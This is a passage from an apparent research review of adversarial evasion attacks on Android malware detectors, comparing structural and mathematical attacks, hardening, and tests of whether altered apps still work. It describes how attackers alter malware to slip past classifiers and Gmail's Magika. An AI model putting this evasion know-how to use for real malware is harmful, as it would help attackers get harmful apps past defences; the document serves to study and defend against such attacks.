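Li, Akil and Bertino retrained the detector on examples from the white-box attack, which reduced that attack's success rate to as little as 3.2 percent. But at false-positive rates of 1 and 2 percent, nearly all the retrained versions were at least as vulnerable to the black-box attack as the original detector. A developer who treated the white-box result as an upper bound on attack success would have wrongly concluded that the retrained detector was also safe from an attacker who knew less. Retraining on the black-box examples helped against the black-box attack, but the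 white-box attack still succeeded every time.

Even retraining a detector against the kind of change an attacker uses may protect it only when the changes are small. Versions trained on small pixel changes resisted attacks of that size, but one failed on every file when the attacker could change each pixel four times as much.

A poor search makes a detector look more robust than it is, whereas giving the attacker too much freedom makes it look less robust. The attack by Scano and colleagues evaded Drebin with an average of 1.0 changed features and Sec-SVM with 6.2, while an earlier white-box attack needed 20.7 and 26.6. Both attackers had full knowledge of the detectors. Judged only by the earlier attack, both detectors would have seemed much harder to evade than they are, and Sec-SVM's hardening would have seemed to achieve very little.

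Gradient masking can mislead a white-box test more thoroughly. It occurs when inputs that would fool a model exist but the model's gradient no longer points towards them. A developer may cause it deliberately or as a side effect of a defence. The attack then searches in the wrong directions and fails, so the model looks robust. Black-box attacks that do not use gradients are unaffected, so *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* treats a black-box attack that beats a white-box one as a warning that the white-box search is failing. It treats a single-step attack that beats a many-step one as the same warning.

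*Measuring the False Sense of Security* adds that a robust model should not lose much accuracy when the tester switches to a stronger attack. Tree-based malware detectors are obvious candidates for these checks, because a zero gradient would make them look almost invulnerable.

Another check from the 2018 paper must be applied more carefully to malware than to images. The check assumes that an attacker who can make unlimited changes should always be able to fool the classifier, so an attack that levels off below 100 percent success must be a poor one. This makes sense for images, because the attacker can replace the whole picture. But a malware author must keep the parts that do the harm, and may only be able to add things. The white-box attack's 64.4 percent against RAMDA could therefore reflect a weak search, a limit of 100 fragments that was too tight, or real resistance to additions.

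A white-box test supplies a minimum for the worst possible damage, because a better search might always find more. The maximum has to come from a proof. For a linear detector, setting Sec-SVM's lower limit to zero provides one, because a detector without negative weights is monotone:

w·(x′ − x) ≥ 0 whenever x′ contains every feature of x

*More Is Never Less* built this version of Drebin, and none of the paper's five attackers evaded it, not even the one with full knowledge. This version's F-measure was 23.6 percent, compared with 30.5 percent for the ordinary version. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker can remove or hide a suspicious feature.

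## Structural and mathematical attacks

In their survey of Android research from 2012 to 2022, Berger and colleagues classify 32 attacks by whether the attacker calculates which changes to make. White-box attackers do, whereas DexGuard scrambles an app's code in much the same way regardless of which detector will examine it.

An attack is structural if the attacker chooses the changes by studying the app's own structure and content. (The survey's term is "pure problem-space attack".) In a mathematical attack, the attacker first solves an abstract problem, such as finding a feature vector with a low score, and then changes the app to match the solution. In their simplest forms, the two look like this:

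structural: z′ = T(z)

mathematical: z′ = arg min s(v), over all v in Ω(z)

T is a procedure that the attacker fixes in advance, and Ω(z) is again the set of altered versions the attacker can make. The function s estimates how malicious the detector will score each version. An attacker can apply T without knowing anything about the detector, but cannot minimise s without a way to calculate it, such as the detector's weights, a surrogate, or the detector's responses to queries.

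### How a calculation becomes a change to an app

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Android HIV*, attacked both MaMaDroid and Drebin mathematically. For MaMaDroid, one version of the attack looks for the smallest change δ to the app's transition probabilities *x* that makes a surrogate neural network label the app benign:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c·L(x + δ)

The first term measures the size of the change. L is large while the surrogate still classifies the app as malicious, and the constant *c* balances the two terms. Each probability must stay between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of all the calls that can follow a given package or family must add up to 1.

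The attacker then has to produce those probabilities in a real app. Suppose java.lang is followed by java.io three times and by android.media once, which gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and the calculated targets are 0.375 and 0.625. Four extra calls to android.media would produce the targets, since 3/8 is 0.375 and 5/8 is 0.625.

The attack reduced MaMaDroid's detection rate from 96 to 1 percent and Drebin's from 97 to 1 percent. Chen and colleagues considered four attackers, all of whom know the features. Some also have the training data, the ability to query the detector, or both, but none has the trained classifier. A mathematical attack therefore doesn't need full knowledge of the detector, though this one does need the features.

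### A related split by search method

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, by Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, divides attacks by how they search for changes. A problem-driven search starts with random changes to the program and uses the results to choose what to try next. A gradient-driven search looks for changes to the program that follow the slope of the detector's score. Hybrid attacks rely heavily on both methods.

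This distinction resembles the survey's, but the two classify some attacks differently. A problem-driven search needs feedback, whereas many structural attacks apply an obfuscation tool once. Pierazzi and colleagues count evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly mutate and recombine candidates and keep the best, as problem-driven, but the survey counts them as mathematical. Berger and colleagues deliberately widened the mathematical category because an earlier split into gradient-driven and problem-driven attacks had no place for other mathematical methods. It even includes EvadeDroid, which Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) describe as a random search.

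### Attacker knowledge in the survey

The survey's main table records an attacker model and an orientation for each attack. Counting its rows gives the following totals.

| Attacker model | Structural | Mathematical |
|---|---|---|
| Zero knowledge | 13 | 2 |
| Black-box | 0 | 3 |
| White-box | 1 | 4 |
| Several models | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 17 | 15 |

Zero-knowledge attacks are mostly structural, while mathematical attacks usually assume more knowledge. Berger and colleagues explain that an attacker who works from the app's structure and content needs no further information, but one who analyses the features mathematically needs more. *MalPurifier* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes obfuscation as an attack that needs neither queries nor knowledge of the classifier.

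Some experimental evidence supports this explanation. Without the target's scores, the mathematical method of He and colleagues did no better than random choice. A calculation is of little use to an attacker if its inputs contain little information about the detector.

However, part of the pattern follows from the definition. For example, the definition Berger and colleagues used in 2020 excludes any attack that uses feedback to choose its changes.

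The choice of targets also matters. Twelve of the thirteen zero-knowledge structural attacks targeted commercial antivirus scanners or sandboxes, which run an app in isolation to observe it. Researchers rarely know how such products work inside, so white-box tests were hardly possible. By contrast, most of the mathematical attacks targeted research detectors such as Drebin, whose features and learning algorithm are public.

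Publication dates further complicate the comparison, because all ten attacks from before 2016 are both structural and zero-knowledge. From 2016 onwards, three of seven structural attacks assume zero knowledge, compared with two of fifteen mathematical ones. The difference remains, but it is based on only five zero-knowledge attacks.

The survey also gives each paper a single row, which hides some variety within papers. It classes the study by Demontis and colleagues as mathematical with several attacker models, although the study includes the DexGuard test, a structural attack with zero knowledge. It classes the attack by Abaid and colleagues as structural, although they edited feature vectors in all but one demonstration. Reclassifying a few such papers would not reverse the pattern, but the exact counts deserve little weight.

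A structural attacker can also know a great deal. One who targets MaMaDroid's features, for example, must know what they are. Berger and colleagues argue that structural attacks need no additional knowledge even when they target particular features, and cite their own attack on MaMaDroid as an example, but the survey's own table lists that attack under several attacker models. Knowledge does not guarantee success, since the one white-box structural attack in the table reduced Drebin's detection rate by only 20 points.

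### Mystique, a mathematical attack with zero knowledge

The survey lists two mathematical attacks as zero-knowledge, Mystique and its successor, Mystique-S. Meng, Xue and colleagues (2016) built Mystique to audit antivirus tools. They manually identified 266 "attack features" (building blocks of harmful behaviour) and 14 "evasion features" (which help to hide it) in 1,260 known malware samples. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to combine these features into new malicious apps.

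The algorithm favours apps that do more harm, use fewer evasion features and escape more tools. It measures the last of these as

F₃(x) = (D₁(x) + D₂(x) + … + D_n(x)) / n

where Dᵢ(x) is 1 if tool *i* detects the app and 0 if it doesn't. This formula gives the attacker a score even when every tool returns only a label. With 57 scanners, for example, each one that changes its verdict moves F₃ by about 1.8 percentage points, so the algorithm can recognise partial progress.

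Mystique therefore used feedback from the tools but no inside knowledge of them. It breaks the survey's pattern but still fits the reason behind it, since the tools' verdicts supplied the function to minimise. Its changes were not blind, so it would not count as zero-knowledge under the 2020 definition.

The tools detected less than 30 percent of the generated apps on average, while the commercial scanners had detected about 72 percent of the older malware that steals private data. The drop does not measure evasion alone, because Mystique assembles new apps instead of altering ones that a detector already catches. Signature-based scanners often miss new malware even when nobody designed it to evade them.

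### HRAT, a "structural attack" that is mathematical

*Structural Attack against Graph Based Android Malware Detection* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents HRAT as the first structural attack on detectors that use call graphs. The survey lists it as mathematical and white-box.

Both descriptions are reasonable, because they use "structural" differently. Let G be an app's call graph and h(G) the features that the detector computes from it. In his thesis, Zhao (2025), in *Defending Against Stealthy Mobile Malware*, contrasts two ways to change those features:

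feature attack: h(G) + δ

HRAT: h(G + ω)

HRAT edits the graph that *h* takes as input, whereas a feature attack edits the numbers that *h* outputs. HRAT can add, delete and reroute parts of the graph. Each point in the graph is a function in the app and each link is a call, so a change to the graph corresponds to a definite change in the code. "Structural" here refers to what the attacker alters, while the survey's distinction concerns how the attacker chooses the alteration.

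HRAT chooses each change in two steps. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, selects the type of change, and then the gradient of an attack objective determines where in the graph to make it. Each change incurs a penalty equal to the number of points and links it affects, so HRAT learns to evade detection with few edits. Zhao explains that always making the smallest edit would work less well, since that edit is adding a single link. The search would only ever add links, even where the app looks malicious because one of its functions has too many links.

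To use HRAT, an attacker needs the training data, the features and the model's parameters. Zhao and colleagues tested it on more than 30,000 apps. It succeeded over 90 percent of the time when they altered only the graphs, and up to 100 percent of the time with real apps.

Zhou and colleagues use "structural" even more loosely, applying it to both HRAT and query-based searches. A reader who sees that a detector resists "structural attacks" could easily assume that this includes blind obfuscation, when the test may have used a quite different kind of attack.

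### Whether mathematical attacks can work with zero knowledge

Berger and colleagues ended their survey by asking whether researchers could create new mathematical attacks for a zero-knowledge attacker. The following year, He and colleagues published a query-based attack that qualifies if zero knowledge allows queries. It uses a statistical search, which counts as mathematical in the survey's broad sense. Mystique, published in 2016, arguably qualifies too, though it built new apps and did not target one particular detector.

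Whether these attacks can work without feedback from the detector remains an open question. An attacker could optimise against a surrogate, but would need data to train it and a guess at the detector's features. The "completely blind" attack of Abaid and colleagues and the language-model attack by Lan and Nait-Abdesselam come closest, but they relied on features that Drebin uses, so both count as partial-knowledge attacks. A truly blind attack, optimised against a guess, might still work by luck or because many detectors share the same weaknesses.

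### Whether mathematical attacks are less threatening

Berger and colleagues also argue that mathematical attacks are too general and so pose a smaller threat than structural ones. A mathematical method does not account for how a change affects the app, so to be safe the attacker only inserts content. That content can be predictable, which lets defenders remove it.

*Android HIV* is their main example. Against MaMaDroid, it inserts calls that do nothing, and a defender could automatically find and discard them before computing the features. In the example with java.lang, discarding the four extra calls would restore the original probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Pierazzi and colleagues similarly criticize an attack that adds permissions the app never uses.

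The objection to inert insertions is sound but does not apply to every mathematical attack. The survey's table allows a rough check of the broader claim.

| | Structural (17 attacks) | Mathematical (15 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Only insert content | 0 | 10 |
| Tested whether altered apps still worked | 7 | 4 |
| Have a figure for the drop in detection | 13 | 14 |
| Have a drop of 100 | 7 | 7 |

Insertion is typical of mathematical attacks, but Berger and colleagues overstate this when they write that most attacks in the survey only insert, since just 10 of the 32 do. The reported drops in detection don't suggest that mathematical attacks are weaker. They were measured on different detectors and apps, so they can't show that mathematical attacks are stronger either. Tests of whether altered apps still work give the survey's argument a little more support, because an attack that breaks the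 malware is no threat. The survey records such a test for only four of the mathematical attacks: HRAT, EvadeDroid, an attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, and one on a neural-network version of Drebin. However, most attacks of both kinds were not tested this way.

Inserted content isn't always easy to remove. Pierazzi and colleagues' mathematical attack on Drebin only inserts content, but it transplants slices of working code from benign apps so that a filter for dead code won't remove them. The survey reports a drop of 100 for this attack. HRAT, which Berger and colleagues acknowledge as an exception, does not rely on insertion alone. Researchers continue to study changes to call graphs, for example in *PhantomCall* (2026).

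Later results also suggest that generality can be an advantage. McFadden and colleagues' learned policy worked on most apps even when the surrogate and target differed, whereas DexGuard's obfuscation did little against Drebin. Structural attacks can still be harmful, as the blind attack through Androguard showed.

The newer mathematical attacks call for caution because many of the altered apps no longer behaved as before when Scano and colleagues re-tested the method of He and colleagues. This partly supports the concern raised in the survey that general methods don't account for what a change does to an app. But the blind structural attack through Androguard also broke some apps, so a developer has to check whether apps still work after each attack, whatever its category.

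### Choosing changes and making them

The distinction is best understood as a difference in how the attacker chooses changes. Both McFadden and colleagues and *More Is Never Less* isolate that choice by giving every attacker the same set of possible changes. In both experiments, the most successful method beat random choice by about 34 percentage points. A better method of choosing can therefore make an attack far more effective without giving the attacker any new ways to change the app.

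An attacker's knowledge of the detector limits how they can choose which changes to make to an app. With no information about the detector, they have nothing to optimise, so a fixed procedure is often the only option. A well-informed attacker can still choose a structural change by reasoning about the app instead of optimising.

The kind of change an attacker makes is separate from the method used to choose it, and often determines which defence will work. A filter for inert code removes useless calls whether an optimiser or a random number generator chose them. Likewise, a monotone detector withstands added features however the attacker chose them, but an ordinary obfuscation tool may defeat it without any mathematics by hiding a suspicious feature.

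## From altered features to a working app

An attacker who knows every weight in Drebin can calculate which features to change, but still needs an app with those features. The extractor Φ has no inverse that would produce one, because many different apps share the same feature vector and some vectors correspond to no working app. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

### Four constraints on a real attack

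*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* lists four constraints on attacks that alter real objects such as apps. One is the set of available transformations, which is part of the attacker's capability and defines the changes they can make.

The altered app must also preserve the malware's behaviour. No procedure can decide in general whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define preserved behaviour through tests:

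result of τ on z = result of τ on z′, for every test τ in a chosen set

Judging an app by a set of tests is practical, but the result depends on who chose the tests, because the same app can pass a lenient set and fail a strict one.

Plausibility means that the app looks genuine to a person who inspects it, so checking it usually takes human judgement. Resistance to preprocessing means that the attack survives any clean-up the operator performs before classifying the app. If A is a clean-up step, the attacker needs A(z′) = z′, so that the step removes nothing. The inert calls in *Android HIV* would fail this requirement if the operator filtered out dead code.

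Scano and colleagues accept that altered apps must be feasible and keep their behaviour, but consider plausibility and resistance to preprocessing optional. They write that no machine-learning malware detector yet performs such clean-up, partly because static analysis easily makes mistakes when it looks for code that never runs. They also point out that an attacker who only has to fool a detector need not convince an analyst, and that nobody has asked human subjects whether the apps from earlier attacks look natural. (Pierazzi and colleagues did compare summary statistics of their altered apps with those of benign apps, and most fell within the normal range.)

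The objection is fair for the research detectors but weaker for an app store, because Google says a human analyst reviews anything suspicious. But an app that passes the automated analysis may never reach an analyst.

### How a side effect can cancel the gain

Changing one feature of an app often changes others. A new call to an Android function may need suitable inputs and supporting code, for example, and these can have features of their own. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unintended changes side-effect features and write them as η:

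Φ(z′) = x + δ + η

If δ is the feature change the attacker wanted and η is its side effects, the score of a linear detector with weights w changes by w·δ + w·η, but the attacker calculated only w·δ. The same addition can have different side effects in two apps, because the effects depend on what each app already contains.

The toy detector with features A to E can illustrate the problem if we add a sixth feature, F, with a weight of 2. The malicious app still scores 2.5, and an attacker with full knowledge still plans to add D and E. Now suppose that every practical way of adding D also adds F.

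| Features the attacker means to add | Expected score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| E | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C and E | 1 | 1 |
| D and E | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| C, D and E | −1 | 1 |

D looked like the most useful feature, but F cancels its effect completely. The feature-space attack succeeds, but no combination of additions gets the real app past the detector. Side effects can also help the attacker. If F had a weight of −1, adding D alone would lower the score to −0.5.

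An attacker who can predict the side effects should therefore rank changes by their total effect on the score. Pierazzi and colleagues considered exact prediction infeasible in general for software. Scano and colleagues found Drebin an easier case, because its features are plain strings and an attacker can usually tell which ones a change will affect.

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that if no permitted feature vector evades the detector, no altered app does either. The reverse holds only if the attacker can set every feature independently, as with the pixels of an image. A feature-space test therefore can't confirm that an attack would work, but it can rule one out as long as the permitted vectors include everything that real changes could produce, side effects included.

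### Whether altered vectors can stand in for altered apps

Developers often harden a detector by adding attack examples to its training data, and they would much rather alter feature vectors than build apps. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) timed both approaches on Windows malware. A standard attack on the vectors took 0.002 seconds per example, while one that modified the programs themselves took 45 seconds, over 22,000 times as long.

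In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) tested whether examples made by altering only an app's features are good enough for Android. They used three detectors, each trained on about 60,000 benign and 4,300 malicious apps. The detectors were Drebin, MaMaDroid with a random forest, and a neural network that uses Drebin's features. The attacker has partial knowledge and knows the features but not the training data or the model.

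They then hardened several copies of each detector. For some copies, they altered 40 malicious training apps with a problem-space attack, added the results to the training data, retrained the detector and repeated the process. For the others, they altered only the feature vectors, using either random noise or a search that lowers the detector's score while keeping the changes small. Finally, they used the problem-space attack on 100 malicious test apps and counted how many each copy caught. Altered vectors would have been an adequate substitute for altered apps if the copies hardened with vectors had caught as many as those hardened with apps.

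The table gives detection rates for five of the ten combinations of detector and attack.

| Detector, and what the attack altered | Original detector | Hardened with apps | Hardened with vectors (search) | Hardened with vectors (noise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, code | 65% | 90% | 80% | 69% |
| Drebin, manifest | 42% | 88% | 53% | 55% |
| Neural network, code | 77% | 80% | 74% | 78% |
| Neural network, manifest | 61% | 88% | 50% | 62% |
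| MaMaDroid, code structure | 0% | 96% | 0% | 0% |

Vectors were a poor substitute in most cases and were useless for MaMaDroid. Berger and colleagues explain that the attack on MaMaDroid moves values between features depending on the app's structure, whereas both vector methods change entries without regard to what those entries represent. Hardening the neural network with the search even made the manifest attack more successful. None of the hardened copies became noticeably worse at classifying unaltered apps.

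The comparison favours the copies hardened with apps, because they trained on the same attack they later faced. Berger and colleagues also tested them against other attacks, with mixed results. The Drebin copy hardened against the code attack in the table caught 75 percent of the apps with altered manifests, far more than the copies hardened with vectors. A copy hardened against a different code attack caught only 51 percent, slightly fewer than either copy hardened with vectors. On the neural network, hardening against either code attack lowered detection of the manifest attack by seven points. Training on real apps therefore doesn't guarantee better protection, because the training examples also need to resemble the attack.

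The test used only 100 apps, so gaps of a few points could easily be due to chance, although the 96-point gap for MaMaDroid could not. The two vector methods were also crude, and Berger and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might do better.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that whether unrealistic examples protect a detector against realistic attacks depends on the field. Easy-to-make, unrealistic examples worked well for network traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers), but brought little or no benefit for text and Windows malware, however many the researchers used. The difference seems to come from how the examples move the feature vector. In the botnet data, unrealistic attacks moved it in much the same direction as realistic ones and about as far, but in the malware data they moved it in a different direction and much less far. A developer could make the same comparison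 on a small sample of real altered apps before relying on altered vectors.

### Testing whether an altered app still works

An attack succeeds only if the altered app both evades the detector and still does its harm:

working success rate = share that evade × share of those that keep their behaviour

If 90 percent of the altered apps evade detection but only half of those still work, the real success rate is 45 percent. A study that uses a weak test of whether apps work will overestimate the share of evading apps that still work, and will therefore overestimate the threat.

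The weakest common test is whether the altered package can be rebuilt and installed. This catches badly damaged files, but the app never runs, so it may still crash when opened. A crash test starts the app, simulates a user and looks for fatal errors. Even an app that runs smoothly may have lost its harmful function, which often works invisibly in the background.

A tester can check for that loss by running the original and altered apps under the same conditions, recording which Android functions each one calls, and comparing the records. Scano and colleagues reviewed ten earlier attacks on Android detectors and found that none had used such a comparison. *DMLDroid*, which is not among the ten, did compare behaviour logs. Berger, Hajaj and Dvir had already found in 2020 that some of their evasive apps no longer worked.

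The attack by Pierazzi and colleagues shows how much a success rate depends on the test and on which apps are counted. They attacked Drebin and Sec-SVM, its hardened version, with full knowledge, using about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. They report that every altered app evaded the detector, but they counted only apps that their software had altered without an error. The software did so for 89.5 percent of the malware against Drebin and 80.4 percent against Sec-SVM. When they aimed well past the decision boundary, these shares fell to 85 and 73.3 percent, presumably because the extra changes created more opportunities for errors. Counting the errors as failed attacks would lower the success rate from 100 percent to between 73 and 90 percent.

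That exclusion is defensible in a study of whether such attacks are possible, since the errors came from a research tool rather than the attack method itself. The errors would still matter to an attacker who relied on the tool. Pierazzi and colleagues also installed and started their altered apps on an emulator, a simulated phone, which they described as a smoke test, a basic check for serious damage. They expected the design of the attack to preserve the apps' behaviour.

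### DroidBreaker's re-test of earlier attacks

In June 2026, Scano and colleagues published a stricter re-test of earlier attacks and a new attack, DroidBreaker. They used malicious apps that the detectors had originally caught, and left out packed apps. They checked whether 100 altered apps per attack would install, then sampled 50 for more demanding tests. They ran each original and its altered version for four minutes on a physical phone, because some malware behaves differently on an emulator.

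An altered app passed the behaviour comparison if it had no fatal errors, the inserted code never ran, and its record included every monitored function that the original called. The table shows the results for attackers with full knowledge of the detector. ADE is an attack from 2020.

| Attack | Installed | Ran without crashing | Kept its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, as released | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
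| The same, after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| The same, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 or 38 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

In 100 attempts against Drebin, the released implementation built only the four apps in the first row, and it built none against Sec-SVM. After one repair, every app installed and so would have passed an installation test, but none of the 50 sampled apps ran properly. After another repair they all ran, but some behaved differently, which a crash test would not have detected.

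According to the paper's table, 32 of the repaired attack's 50 apps kept their behaviour, but according to its text, 38 did. Nothing else in the paper shows which figure is correct. DroidBreaker did better either way, by 28 percentage points with the lower figure or 16 with the higher one.

Scano and colleagues found that the stability of the released implementation depends heavily on the versions of several supporting programs, and they needed the original researchers' help to get the best results. Its failures therefore do not mean that the 2019 results were wrong, but they do show that an outsider could not simply download the attack and use it.

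ADE's figures are harder to compare with the others because they come from different apps, which may have been easier or harder to alter. ADE could not produce any working packages from the apps in the new study, so Scano and colleagues tested altered apps that ADE's developers had released. All 50 installed, but 30 crashed and another 12 behaved differently from the originals.

DroidBreaker's result of 46 out of 50 may slightly understate its reliability. Two of the four failures also occurred when the researchers unpacked and rebuilt the original app without altering it, and in the other two the monitoring software could not record all the calls. But similar problems could have caused some of the rival attack's failures too.

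The comparison also does not fully show whether an altered app can still do harm. It checks that the same functions appear, but not that they appear in the same order or handle the same data. An app that calls the function for sending a message but sends the wrong text would pass. Some malicious behaviour may also take longer than four minutes to start. An app can also fail when the alteration broke nothing, because two runs of the same program sometimes differ. Running each unaltered app twice would show how often that happens, but the paper does not report doing this.

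### Fewer changes and fewer side effects

Scano and colleagues trace much of the older attack's fragility to its side effects. The planned changes averaged 5.0 features against Drebin and 13.3 against Sec-SVM, but the finished apps differed from the originals in about four times as many features against Drebin and twice as many against Sec-SVM. Despite these extra features, the repaired attack always evaded both detectors. The attack also altered about 914 components per app on average and made the apps 24 percent larger.

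DroidBreaker also evaded both detectors every time. It changed far fewer features (1.0 and 6.2 on average), altered only 8.6 components per app, and increased app size by 0.17 percent.

Those feature counts match the results of a feature-space attack that could change any feature on its own, so side effects made almost no difference against these two detectors. Side effects therefore depend partly on how the attack is engineered, and a developer shouldn't count on them to stop an attacker who knows the detector. The result may not carry over to detectors such as MaMaDroid, where one change to the code can affect many transition probabilities.

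### The comparison with queries

Scano and colleagues also compared DroidBreaker with the query-based method of He and colleagues. He and colleagues had designed their changes to leave the malware's functions intact. Both attackers see only the detector's scores. The comparison used malware from 2018 and from 2020 to 2022, with 100 apps per detector.

| Average attack success | He and colleagues, 2018 malware | DroidBreaker, 2018 malware | He and colleagues, 2020–2022 malware | DroidBreaker, 2020–2022 malware |
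|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 queries | 69% | 96% | 11% | 85% |
| 40 queries | 84% | 96% | 31% | 92% |
| 40 queries, working apps only (estimate) | 48% | 88% | 18% | 84% |

The averages for 2018 cover Drebin, Sec-SVM, APIGraph and MaMaDroid. The averages for the newer malware leave out MaMaDroid, which detected only 36 percent of that malware even before the attack.

The estimates in the last row multiply the raw success rates by the share of sampled apps that kept their behaviour, which was 46 of 50 for DroidBreaker and 28 of 50 for the older method. The older method's share is probably too high. Only 66 of 100 sampled apps passed its installation test, yet 42 of the 50 in the crash test ran without crashing, so those 50 must have come mostly or entirely from the apps that installed. Including the installation failures would reduce the older method's working success rate on the 2018 malware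 from 48 percent to about 31 percent.

Some of DroidBreaker's advantage comes from its ability to hide existing features as well as add new ones, while the older method only adds them. But the older method also altered far more components per app, averaging 3,817 in the 2018 malware and 9,317 in the newer malware, compared with 337 and 328 for DroidBreaker. This makes it less surprising that the older method broke more apps.

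DroidBreaker also reduced detection by commercial scanners. With at most ten queries per app, it lowered the share of about 70 scanners that flagged each malicious app from an average of 27 percent to 13 percent. As a control, the researchers replaced only the apps' digital signatures, which lowered the average to 22 percent, so over a third of the drop came from the new signatures rather than from changes to the apps' content.

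The stricter tests lower the estimates of what the older attacks achieved, but they give no reason to think that Drebin or Sec-SVM can resist a better-built attack. Many of the broken apps had fooled the classifier and failed only because the attack had damaged the malware. DroidBreaker evaded the same detectors with apps that mostly kept working, both with full knowledge of the detector and with only its scores.

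## Which attacker to assume when testing a detector

The result of a robustness test can depend almost entirely on what the attacker knows. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) attacked PAD-SMA, an Android defence that combines a neural network with a second model that looks for altered apps. The attack succeeded on 3.3 percent of the malware when the attacker knew the network but was unaware of the second model, and on 94.6 percent when the attacker knew both.

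### Matching the attacker to the question

A white-box test suits a developer who wants to know how badly a detector could fail. *Enhancing Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware Samples* (2018) proposed using the best white-box attack as an upper limit on what grey-box attackers can achieve. This works if both can make the same changes and the white-box search is good. McFadden and colleagues also used white-box attackers to test hardened detectors. A less informed attacker might fail only because it doesn't know enough about the detector, which would make the detector look more robust than it is.

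A partial-knowledge test can measure how much a leak would help an attacker. The developer runs the same attack twice, once with the real component and once with a substitute, and compares the success rates. In *More Is Never Less*, for example, a leaked feature list would raise the success rate of attackers who insert code at random by about 20 points, but it would not help an attacker who already had a copy of the detector.

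A zero-knowledge test estimates how exposed the detector is to outsiders. The developer has to decide whether outsiders can query the detector. The test should also include random changes, since these worked well against Drebin.

The gap between the white-box result and the outsider's result shows how much of the protection depends on secrecy. For PAD-SMA, hiding the second model alone accounted for 91 percentage points of that gap.

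### The dispute over realism

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Kerckhoffs's principle has since become a general rule of security engineering that protection should not depend on a secret design, because designs tend to leak and are harder to replace than keys. For malware detectors, the principle favours white-box tests.

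Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, object that such tests have little to do with what attackers do. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and found no incident that involved gradient calculations. They also examined data from a security company's phishing detector, which gave uncertain results for some 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike the training data. In a small sample of the others, the researchers found decades-old tricks.

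Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that research does a poor job of measuring the effort and money an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Query counts therefore don't measure human effort. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences they reviewed, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

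Real systems also have more than one layer. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has early layers that block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model in isolation when in practice it is part of a larger pipeline.

This evidence has gaps. An incident database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and malware that evades a detector may go unnoticed. The 9,000 web pages were the ones the detector was unsure about, so an attack that made a page look clearly benign would not have been among them. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove their answer.

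Attackers can have white-box access to a model used in production, as the case of Gmail shows. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied Magika, a neural network that Gmail used to identify an attachment's type and send it to a suitable malware scanner. Google had published the trained model, and Gmail ran the same version. By changing 13 bytes while keeping the file format intact, the researchers misled Magika in 90 percent of cases. With Google's permission, they also got a malicious file through Gmail to their own account.

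That last demonstration used a file that popular antivirus scanners already missed and that had to avoid several other checks. It doesn't show how often criminals try this. But it weakens the argument that layers protect a system, because one layer's mistake kept the file from reaching the scanner most likely to catch it.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) restates the realism argument for network intrusion detectors. It argues that simple blind changes are the most practical attack, and that most defences against gradient-based attacks are not worthwhile, because outsiders cannot see such a detector's gradients or easily query it. This argument only partly applies to Android, where a detector may run on the attacker's own phone. Blind or random changes have also defeated several research detectors, so attackers' preference for simple methods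 does not make a detector safe.

The two positions are compatible if the developer reports both kinds of test. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. A developer who follows Kerckhoffs's principle can still use such a defence, but cannot assume that an attacker's knowledge will stay limited.

### What secrecy buys

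Keeping a detector's weights secret protects it poorly. Unlike a random cryptographic key, the weights come from training data, and two models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. An attacker can therefore often learn about a detector's mistakes by studying a similar model.

Nasr and colleagues measured how much keeping a model's parameters secret helps when they looked for ways to protect Gmail. They retrained Magika with a different random seed and treated the new parameters as secret. An attack prepared on one substitute model then succeeded 35 percent of the time with ten changed bytes, compared with at least 90 percent for an attacker who had the real parameters. But an attacker who trained several substitutes and fooled all of them at once did almost as well as with the real model. A purpose-built defence, which Google has deployed in Gmail, worked better. Even a well-resourced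 attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 percent of the time.

Operators can withhold other things too.

| What the operator withholds | What the attacker loses | What may replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The exact effect of each change | A surrogate, or a copy taken from a device |
| Training data | The best material for a surrogate | Public apps from similar sources |
| Features | Knowledge of which changes matter | Published designs, or the detector's responses |
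| Scores | Signs of partial progress | Labels, combined with practice on a surrogate |
| Query access | All feedback | A surrogate, or a copy of the detector |

McFadden and colleagues' experiments suggest how much some of these help an attacker. They trained their attack on a surrogate and used it in two ways. In one, they altered each app until it evaded the surrogate, then submitted it to the real detector once. In the other, the attack could query the real detector up to 20 times and see the labels. The table shows the average success rates.

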